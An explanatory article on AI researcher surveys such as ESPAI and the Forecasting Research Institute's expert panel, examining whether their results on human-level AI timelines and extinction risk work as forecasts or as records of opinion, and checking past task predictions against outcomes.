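# Surveys of AI researchers as forecasts and as measures of what the field believes

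## What have AI researchers been asked about the future of AI?

In surveys of AI researchers, people who publish research on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will be able to do certain things, and how good or bad the results will be for humanity. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, under its lead researcher Katja Grace. AI Impacts has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has kept nearly all the questions the same from one round, or wave, to the next. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of the latest results, lists 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents for the four waves.

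AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. The answers therefore don't reflect developments in AI between those dates.

The other main surveys include a poll of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers machine learning researchers' views on safety and regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues reported in 2025 on more than 4,000 researchers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts forecasting questions to a standing group and is the source of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

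### Who answers, and how

In the first two waves, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. Since 2023 it has also invited people who published at the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. Most machine learning research appears at conferences, so the six venues cover much of the field's most prominent peer-reviewed work. The organisers send a personal invitation to everyone who published at one of the venues in the chosen year and whose email address they can find. They do not judge who counts as an expert or circulate an open link. For the 2024 wave they wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents.

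The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people's worry about AI, or impatience with such worry, would have less influence on whether they took part. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that respondents receive $50 and need about 15 minutes. Before the launch, test respondents work through the questions while explaining aloud how they interpret them.

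Fifteen minutes is far too short for the whole questionnaire, so AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents. In 2023, each person estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, which yielded around 250 estimates per task. A low number of answers therefore doesn't mean that people skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

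Random assignment also lets researchers test how wording affects answers. AI Impacts often writes two or three versions of a question and gives each to a different random group. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the wording.

### Questions about dates

All four waves use two definitions of human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 wave, gives both in full. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They are also asked to consider whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to assume that scientific work continues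 "without major negative disruption".

Half the respondents then estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues call these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings, and each respondent keeps the same one throughout. Someone with a settled view should give the same forecast under either framing, but in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group's aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, compared with 34 years for the fixed-years group. AI Impacts does not know which framing is more accurate, and it gives them equal weight when combining them.

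Full automation of labour (FAOL) describes human-level AI in terms of jobs. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. This question, too, is about feasibility, not adoption. Respondents first estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automatable, and finally estimate when FAOL will arrive. In the first wave, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers were a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years, 50% within 100 years and 90% within 200 years.

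In the 2024 wave, the even-odds date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, even though machines that could do every task could seemingly do every job. Every earlier wave also put FAOL later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They note that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and that only the FAOL question comes after questions about particular jobs, which may make people think harder about obstacles. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

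Nobody in particular need have given the date 2042. To get it, AI Impacts takes each respondent's three points and fits a gamma distribution to them, a standard curve for waiting times. The result is that person's probability F(t) that the milestone will have arrived by year t. AI Impacts then averages the curves of all n respondents:

F_average(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline date is the year in which respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 45% and 15%, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2045, even though only one of them thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then.

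Researchers also answer the same kinds of questions about 39 narrower tasks, which range from folding laundry to proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to.

### Questions about extinction, concern and preference

The survey became famous for its question about extinction. AI Impacts asked researchers what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". It included disempowerment to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity even though some people survive. As Grace concedes, the answers therefore don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction.

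The question has three versions, and each respondent sees one of them. The first is general, the second narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third adds a limit of 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version and the version with the time limit, but 10% for the version about control, even though loss of control is only one of the ways the general version could come true. All respondents also answer a separate question about the long-run effects of HLMI. They assume that it will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

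Respondents also rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years, without giving a probability. TIME's *Katja Grace* quotes one scenario as "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population". The usual summary is the share of respondents who choose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In 2024 the highest share was 83%, for the spread of false information such as deepfakes. These ratings are hard to turn into beliefs about the future because, as Grace and colleagues note, they do not show how much of the concern comes from a scenario's likelihood and how much from its severity.

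Researchers have also been asked about their preferences. One question asks which speed of worldwide AI development over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that all projects speed up or slow down equally. The five options range from much slower to much faster. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Another question asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with the present level. AI Impacts defines this as work aimed primarily at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples include policy research and making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, so respondents who want more safety research may not have extinction in mind. In 2024, 72% wanted more or much more.

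### Median, mean and threshold share

Three summary figures recur in accounts of the extinction question, and they can move independently of one another. Take nine invented answers, in per cent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 80

The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 144 divided by 9, or 16%. The threshold share is the proportion of people whose answer is at least some chosen value. Four of the nine people answered at least 10%, so the share for that threshold is 44%. Because people favour round numbers, changing "at least 10%" to "more than 10%" can change the result. Here it would reduce the count from four people to three.

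If the most worried person lowered their answer from 80% to 35%, the mean would fall from 16% to 11%, while the median and the threshold share would stay the same. If instead the person in the middle went from 5% to 10%, the median would double and the threshold share would rise to 56%, but the mean would rise only from 16% to 16.6%. A few very high answers can thus pull the mean far above what most people said. How high those answers are doesn't affect the median, but it can jump when a handful of people near the middle change from one round number to the next.

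The real answers are distributed in much the same way, with means well above the medians. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version of the extinction question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. For the three versions together, with 1,489 answers, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2% and reports that 51% of the answers were 10% or above. Because that share is so close to half, the median only just reaches 10%, the figure given in SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

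A set of medians also may not describe any single respondent's view. In the first wave, the median answers for the five long-run outcomes of HLMI were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%.

### Prediction or mood

The press has presented these figures both as forecasts and as a record of what researchers think. When the 2023 results appeared, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as the scientists' joint estimate that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median for loss of control was 10%, not 5%, and the question also covered disempowerment, which Gizmodo left out. The article also treated the midpoint of widely scattered guesses as a measured risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described a series of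 such headlines and quoted Grace, who explained the survey's appeal more modestly: "People are interested in what AI researchers think about these things." Portfolio, writing about the 2024 wave, told its readers to take the numbers as a warning and not as a prophecy.

Researchers as well as journalists contribute to the confusion between opinions and forecasts. Grace and colleagues write of "aggregate forecasts" but also warn that experts' predictions are no "reliable guide to objective truth". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, includes expert surveys among those methods but gives as their strength that they capture what domain experts believe. In her FAQ, Grace defends the survey on both grounds. She says the answers refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. For this opinion reading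 of the survey, the answers need only be sincere and reasonably typical of the field. She also argues that every policy on AI is a bet on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. That argument depends on the forecast reading, which requires the answers to carry some information about what will happen.

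## What is the difference between a forecast and a report of opinion?

Suppose a researcher tells AI Impacts that HLMI has an even chance of arriving by 2042. Judging that answer as a forecast requires waiting to see when HLMI arrives. Its accuracy as a report of opinion depends on whether the researcher really thinks so and whether other researchers think much the same, regardless of what happens in 2042.

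A survey result is accurate as a forecast if it matches what happens, and accurate as a report of opinion if it matches the distribution of beliefs across the field at the time of the survey, including the beliefs of people who never replied.

A forecast is harder to check when it is a probability, because a single outcome can't show that 5% was wrong. Forecasters therefore score many answers together. A common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An answer of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does, and over hundreds of questions good forecasters average lower scores than bad ones. The extinction question isn't part of such a series, so anyone who reads its answers as forecasts has to judge their reliability by how well researchers do on questions whose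 outcomes people can check.

### What counts as an error

Many problems spoil a survey under both readings, but not all of them do.

| What goes wrong | Judged as a forecast | Judged as a report of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sincerely believe something false about the future | An error | No error: the survey should record the false belief |
| People with unusual views don't reply | An error only if their absence moves the result away from the outcome | An error |
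| The wording pushes answers up or down | An error, unless it happens to push them towards the outcome | An error |
| Respondents guess in a hurry | An error, though it may shrink when many answers are averaged | An error, and it can make people seem to disagree when they don't |
| Nobody can tell afterwards whether the event happened | Nobody can check the answer | No error, if respondents understood the question in the same way |

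A survey can report opinion accurately and still be wrong as a forecast, and the reverse is also possible. If every AI researcher in the world replies and, after careful thought, sincerely predicts that HLMI will arrive in 2040, the survey is a perfect report of opinion. If HLMI then arrives in 2070, the forecast was wrong by thirty years. If instead only forty people reply, nearly all from one optimistic part of the field, and HLMI arrives in the year they named, their forecast was right, but anyone who had quoted it as the view of AI researchers would have misled people.

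Answers of 0% show how much the standard matters. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported that a quarter of respondents in the second wave put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from HLMI at 0%. Commenting on Grace's post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that nobody can legitimately round a probability down to zero, because this amounts to claiming infinite odds. Another replied that whole percentages are a natural choice for someone who has to divide 100% among five outcomes.

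A forecast is judged against what happens, and a report of opinion against what the respondent believes. Some forecasting contests use a logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(p) when an event that was assigned probability p happens. The penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1%, and infinite for 0%. As a report of opinion, though, "0%" conveys quite well that the respondent doesn't expect the event to happen.

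### A model of an answer

A simple model helps to separate these problems:

answer = considered belief + effect of wording + momentary noise

A person's considered belief is what they would say after some thought, and would say again if someone worded the question differently or asked it on another day. The effect of wording is shared by everyone who sees the same version of a question. Noise varies from person to person and from day to day, and includes hasty guesses, misreadings and a liking for round numbers. A person with no view has no considered belief, so their answer is a non-attitude, made up only of the effect of wording and noise.

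The belief may itself be wrong about the world. For a question about dates, the two kinds of error are then:

opinion error = answer − belief = wording + noise

forecast error = answer − outcome = (belief − outcome) + wording + noise

The error in a forecast combines the error in reporting the researcher's opinion with the error in the opinion itself. The two can partly or wholly cancel, so the forecast error isn't always the larger one. If a researcher believes HLMI will arrive in 2060, the question's wording leads them to answer 2045, and HLMI arrives in 2045, then the forecast is exactly right even though the report of opinion is off by fifteen years. But nobody could have counted on that beforehand, so it gives no reason to trust the next survey.

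Noise mostly cancels out in the average of a thousand answers if it is as likely to push an answer up as down, but a larger sample doesn't reduce the effect of a question's wording. AI Impacts gives different wordings to random groups, which shows how much the answers differ between wordings, but not which wording produces answers closest to what people believe.

The format of a question can greatly change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier survey by the institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. One of the researchers behind the institute's panel replied that this reflects the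 special difficulty of measuring very small probabilities more than the influence of wording in general. Either way, the two medians can't both be close to what respondents would believe after careful thought.

### A hundred researchers with one belief

Small probabilities are also hard to measure because random errors in the answers can be much larger upwards than downwards. Someone who believes the probability is 5% can give an answer that is at most 5 points too low, but up to 95 points too high.

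Take a hundred researchers who all believe, on reflection, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%. They answer in a hurry, and their answers come out like this:

| Answer | Number of researchers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 25 |
| 50% | 10 |

The median is still 5%. The mean is (20 × 1 + 45 × 5 + 25 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 100, or 9.95%, almost double what anyone believes. More than half of that mean comes from the ten people who answered 50%. 35% of the researchers also appear to see a risk of at least 10%, though none do.

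Careless answers can therefore make a survey unreliable as a record of opinion, as well as a forecast. In this example the median remains accurate, but the mean and the threshold share, which are just as popular in headlines, are badly wrong. The survey also seems to show a field split between relaxed and alarmed researchers, although all hundred agree.

Neither surveying ten thousand such people nor repeating the survey a year later would help. If people hurry in the same way each time, about 35% will again answer 10% or more, so the figure will look stable. Only a panel, which surveys the same people each time, could reveal the problem, by showing that those who said 50% last year were no more likely than anyone else to say it this year.

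The median can also be distorted, since it can jump from one round number to the next. That may be why the 2022 wave, like the 2023 one, had a median of 10% for loss of control but only 5% for the general question. Grace called this result weird and suggested it might have arisen only because different people were asked the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

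None of this shows which summary is the best forecast. If the evidence supported a risk of 10%, all hundred researchers would have underestimated it, and the mean would be closer to 10% than the median, even though the median describes their opinions more accurately.

### From missing pieces to dates

A belief about a date has at least two parts, though the model treats it as a single number. A researcher has to judge what AI still lacks, then convert that judgment into years. People can be good at one of these steps and poor at the other.

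This argument came up in an online forum after the 2023 survey, whose aggregate dates for HLMI and FAOL were almost seventy years apart. One participant took the gap as a sign that the typical respondent hadn't thought about the question enough, or sanely enough, for the answers to count as evidence. Another replied that expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting are separate skills. Even if a researcher has a sound understanding of what AI still lacks, their published timeline will shift with every change in the question if they translate that understanding into dates erratically.

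On this view, the dates are best read loosely, and the difference between 15 and 23 years means nothing. An answer of under five years means roughly that the researcher thinks all the main components exist and the rest is engineering, while an answer of many decades means that the researcher thinks important pieces are missing and has no idea how to begin on them.

The first participant accepted part of this but doubted that the skills are so separate, since judging the size of a gap seems closely related to judging how long it will take to close. The reply was that this depends on what closing the gap requires. An expert can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, but hardly anyone can predict when an insight will come.

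Researchers may be competent judges of which abilities AI still lacks even if the survey is a poor guide to their views. A reader sees only the dates they give, and can infer their views from those dates only if most respondents translate in a similar way. If one person says "40 years" of a problem that another would call "15 years", the answers don't reveal that the two agree about the problem. Asking researchers directly which abilities are missing would be a better way to learn their views than asking them for dates.

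### What the surveyors wanted to know

Müller and Bostrom explicitly treated their survey as a report of opinion. They wanted to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions, and they thought poorly of the record of AI predictions, which tend to put success about 25 years away no matter when they are made. In their invitation to the hundred most-cited AI authors, they warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied, and they especially urged people who considered the exercise futile to take part.

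By that standard the survey fell well short, since only 170 of 549 people answered. The response rate was 65% among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, where optimists were likely to gather, and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, and three replied. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI sooner than that group's median, so there was no sign that people who expected it later had been less willing to answer. But three replies are weak evidence, and people who still refuse after a personal appeal may differ most from those who answered.

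Some of their other choices are also a bigger problem for a report of opinion than for a forecast. When asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, 28 people answered "never", and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. That excludes a sixth of the respondents, all at the sceptical end, which is a serious omission in a report of opinion. They also asked which research approaches looked promising before they asked about dates, hoping that respondents would think about what HLMI involves and so predict better. This is sensible preparation for a forecast, but it may change the existing views that a survey of opinion is meant to record.

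The choice of summary statistic also mattered. The median answer for the even-odds year was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could name any year up to 5000 but none in the past. A report of opinion can include both figures and the spread, but someone who wants a prediction has to choose between dates 41 years apart.

At the end of their paper, Müller and Bostrom nevertheless draw a conclusion about the world from opinions. They write that experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this should be reason enough to study its effects in time. This argument works only if the experts' opinions are some evidence of what will happen. Müller and Bostrom seem to have noticed this, because they add an argument that doesn't depend on the survey. They say they know of no compelling reason why progress would halt, or why superintelligent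 systems would be good for humanity.

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by contrast, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues presented the results of their 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors as forecasts that could improve policy and decision-making. Several of their technical choices suit that purpose. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to verify than when it would be feasible, as AI Impacts had asked in 2016. They planned to score the answers as more milestones came due. They combined respondents' probability curves by taking the median of each of the two parameters that define a gamma curve, rather than averaging the curves, partly because earlier research had linked this method to more accurate forecasts.

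But a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks HLMI may never come. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and think it partly explains why their combined curve rises so steeply.

In their conclusion, they fall back on treating the answers as a report of opinion. They concede that the forecasts are not necessarily accurate, since leading experts aren't always the best forecasters and the HLMI answers depended on the framing. The fixed-probabilities group gave timelines 57% shorter than the fixed-years group, although this difference would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. They argue that the answers still show what the people who build AI think about its future, and that these beliefs could influence what those people work on.

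A survey can be an accurate report of opinion even if the beliefs it reports turn out to be false. But framing effects appear in the error formulas for both forecasts and reports of opinion. If the form of the question moves the date by half, the survey is an unreliable guide to what researchers think about dates as well as to the dates themselves.

A commenter below Grace's 2022 post, who added that they did not represent AI Impacts, wrote that for "people in epistemic positions similar to ours", such surveys are not very useful for revising one's own view of timelines or of the chance of catastrophe, but very useful for learning what machine learning researchers think. How useful a survey is as a forecast depends partly on what its reader already knows. The commenter was addressing a forum whose readers argue about AI timelines all the time and would learn little from a stranger's quick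 guess. A legislator who has never thought about the subject might reasonably learn more from the same guess.

### When the outcome is itself an opinion

Some questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) combine the two targets by asking respondents to forecast opinions. The first LEAP survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. The panel's vote will show how accurate these forecasts were.

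The institute chose this roundabout design because no instrument can measure whether progress has been "rapid". A vote supplies an agreed outcome, without which nobody can score the answers or reward the accurate ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a related method called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgments.

The institute first wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that respondents had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Similarly, expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. By 2 December the institute had corrected both its report and its public announcement, which now state that the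 average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

The difference is easy to work out. Let p be a panellist's own probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel they expect to vote "rapid" if it happens, and b the share they expect to vote "rapid" if it doesn't. Then:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The expected share equals p for every value of p only if a is 100% and b is zero, meaning that the whole panel votes correctly. Two panellists who disagree widely about the future can also give the same answer. One who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 80% of colleagues to recognise it and 10% to vote "rapid" otherwise, has an expected share of 24%. Another who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely, but expects only 40% of the panel to recognise it and 8% to vote "rapid" otherwise, also arrives at 24%.

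Full agreement in 2030 seems unlikely. One of the institute's researchers replied to the post that some participants thought the slow scenario had already come true, while the post's author regarded the same scenario as close to human-level AI. Respondents also could not choose "none of these", so even a true probability would only be the chance that a scenario fits better than the other two. The researcher accepted the criticism that the report should have said so, but defended the use of a predicted vote because it allows the institute to reward accuracy.

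To learn what panellists expect, the institute would also have to ask for their own probabilities. Those answers would be reports of opinion, and the institute could not score them against a vote in 2030.

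## How accurate have the surveys' predictions been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI, but AI Impacts has also asked about narrower tasks in every wave, and some of those predictions can now be checked. If researchers' answers are useless as predictions, their record on these tasks should be poor.

A task's 50% date is the date by which a group of forecasters gives it an even chance of being feasible. If the group is calibrated, about half of the tasks whose 50% dates have passed should have become feasible by those dates. A much higher share would mean that the group expected progress too late, and a much lower share that it expected progress too soon.

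Tasks whose predicted dates are still in the future don't belong in this count. In mid-2023, a task predicted for 2026 could have been achieved early or still be pending, but it could not yet be late. Counting only the early achievements among such tasks makes researchers look too cautious, however good their forecasts were.

### The 2016 wave against events

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander compared the median 50% dates for 32 tasks from the first wave with the years in which AI first managed them. He calls judging those years hard and subjective. He counted six tasks that came earlier than researchers expected and six that came later or were overdue, and concluded that researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". They had named the exact year for playing poker well enough to win the World Series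 (2019) and for writing a high school history essay (2023).

By the dates he lists, seven tasks were actually late, or eight counting one that was half a year late. A bigger problem is that the early and late tasks came from different parts of the list. All six early tasks, which include writing simple Python code and answering open-ended factual questions, had 50% dates of 2026. That was three years away, so no task in this group could have been late yet.

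Nine tasks were predicted for dates up to the end of 2022. AI met the predicted date only for poker. It was half a year late in sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and a year late on two other tasks. In 2023 it still could not do the other five: beat the best humans at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, beat novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of training, fold laundry, and handle telephone banking.

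Judged by due dates alone, researchers expected AI to achieve these tasks too early, but the evidence is weak. If nine independent tasks each had an even chance of being achieved on time, two or fewer would be about 9% of the time. Advances in AI also aren't independent, since one new system can achieve several tasks at once. Researchers may have been too cautious about the 15 tasks they predicted for 2026. Six had been achieved by mid-2023, so two more by the end of 2026 would bring the share to just over half. The count of six is also uncertain, because Alexander marks two of them, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as achieved in one table but not in another.

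### Tasks that machines could already do

The answers from summer 2022 look worse. By mid-2023, AI could do nine of the same 32 tasks, all before their new 50% dates. No task could yet have been late, because the earliest of those dates was 2024. But eight of the nine came so early that the respondents' answers had implied less than a 10% chance of AI doing them by then. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about one task in ten, or three of the 32, would come that early.

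AI had mastered three of the nine tasks before the 2022 survey began. A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents put this milestone in 2027. AI had been able to classify unfamiliar objects and write simple Python algorithms since 2021, but respondents put both in 2025. AI Impacts had left these tasks on the list so that its surveys would stay comparable. Respondents could have answered "zero years", and a few did. Others may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so interpreted the tasks as harder than they were.

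Alexander checks this excuse against five tasks that ChatGPT mastered about three months after the survey closed. AI couldn't yet do these tasks when researchers answered, so the questions involved no trick. The median forecasts were that AI would need five, four, five, ten and nine years. However, one product mastered all five tasks, so the misses don't amount to five separate failures.

Respondents also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't by June 2023.

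Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. Someone who always answers "six years" will name 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the task is achieved in 2023, the first answer will be off by one year and the second by five, although the same habit produced both. Between the two waves, the 50% dates moved later by a median of three years. They would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and would have moved by six years if respondents had kept to a fixed number of years, so the actual shift was halfway between. Grace and colleagues also found that the dates had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 wave. The first wave's apparent success may therefore be partly due to the year in which AI Impacts happened to ask.

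### Four milestones from the 2023 wave

In 2023, researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. They gave two of these, building an entire payment processing site from scratch and fine-tuning an open-source language model without human help, at least a 50% chance by 2028. A public demonstration is enough to show that a task is feasible, but a task may be feasible without one, because the question was whether a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

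Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is one of the seven machine learning problems in the RE-Bench test. A score of 0 matches the starting code supplied with a problem, and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 in 2025. That average covers only five of the seven problems, and all of them provide starting code and quick feedback, which real projects often lack. The result is still good evidence that AI reached the milestone at least two years before its 50% date.

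The evidence on the payment site is less direct. By the end of 2025, the best AI system could solve 80.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in Python. But most of these problems require small repairs to existing code rather than building a whole site that handles money. The score makes it plausible that AI has reached the milestone, but doesn't prove it.

Researchers expected much slower progress in mathematics. VentureBeat reported that they gave a 50% chance of AI proving theorems fit for a top journal within 22 years, and of it solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematics papers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many of the papers include proofs that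 a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

If even a few of these results meet the standard of a top journal, the first mathematical milestone came about 19 years before its 50% date. It is harder to judge whether the second has been reached. OpenAI used the same model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem, but a company's claim is weak evidence until other mathematicians have accepted the proof.

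These four milestones can't show how accurate the wave's forecasts were overall. None of their 50% dates has passed, so none could have counted as late, and all four come from software and mathematics, where AI has advanced quickly. A fairer test will be possible at the end of 2033, when at least half of the 33 tasks should be feasible if the group was well calibrated.

### Forecasters asked in other ways

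ESPAI's respondents are experts on AI, not on forecasting, and they answer quickly and without a reward for accuracy. Other projects differ in one or more of these ways. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. Some were specialists in fields such as AI or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated progress in AI.

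That tournament began in the same summer as the second ESPAI wave, and its participants were wrong about AI in the same direction. They had weeks to think and an incentive to be accurate, so haste alone can't explain the ESPAI respondents' mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, has had similar trouble. In late 2025 it asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030.

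The institute adds that the problem set changes over time, so later scores may be lower, although the question will now resolve at 33% or more. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a forecast of 14% corresponds to about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so by that measure GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a gap of three problems is a small basis for judging by how much.

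Another group did better. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited readers to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. The 421 who took part weren't typical researchers. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of the group expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

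| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
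| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and the other three missed, some too high and some too low. Some of the misses may be due to flaws in the benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the full 500, had tests that reject correct solutions, so a score of 88% may have been harder to reach than the forecasters had reason to think.

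Respondents' forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Revenue was almost double what they forecast. They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own official risk rating in each of several areas. In the three areas where the question could be settled, their median answers were 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised its rating in all three. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to show much about accuracy.

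The AI Digest's results can't show that its readers are better forecasters than ESPAI's respondents, because the readers had an easier task. They knew the current scores and had to predict a number on an existing scale one year ahead. ESPAI's respondents had to decide for themselves what would count as success and how far AI was from it. People can make good short-range forecasts when they have a measured trend to extend, but there is no such trend for HLMI.

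### Why the distant dates look weaker

Portfolio reports that forecasts in the 2024 wave reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098. These dates are hard to reconcile, since machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

If both arrive in the same year, whichever year that is, at least one of the two dates must be wrong by 28 years or more, because 2042 and 2098 are 56 years apart.

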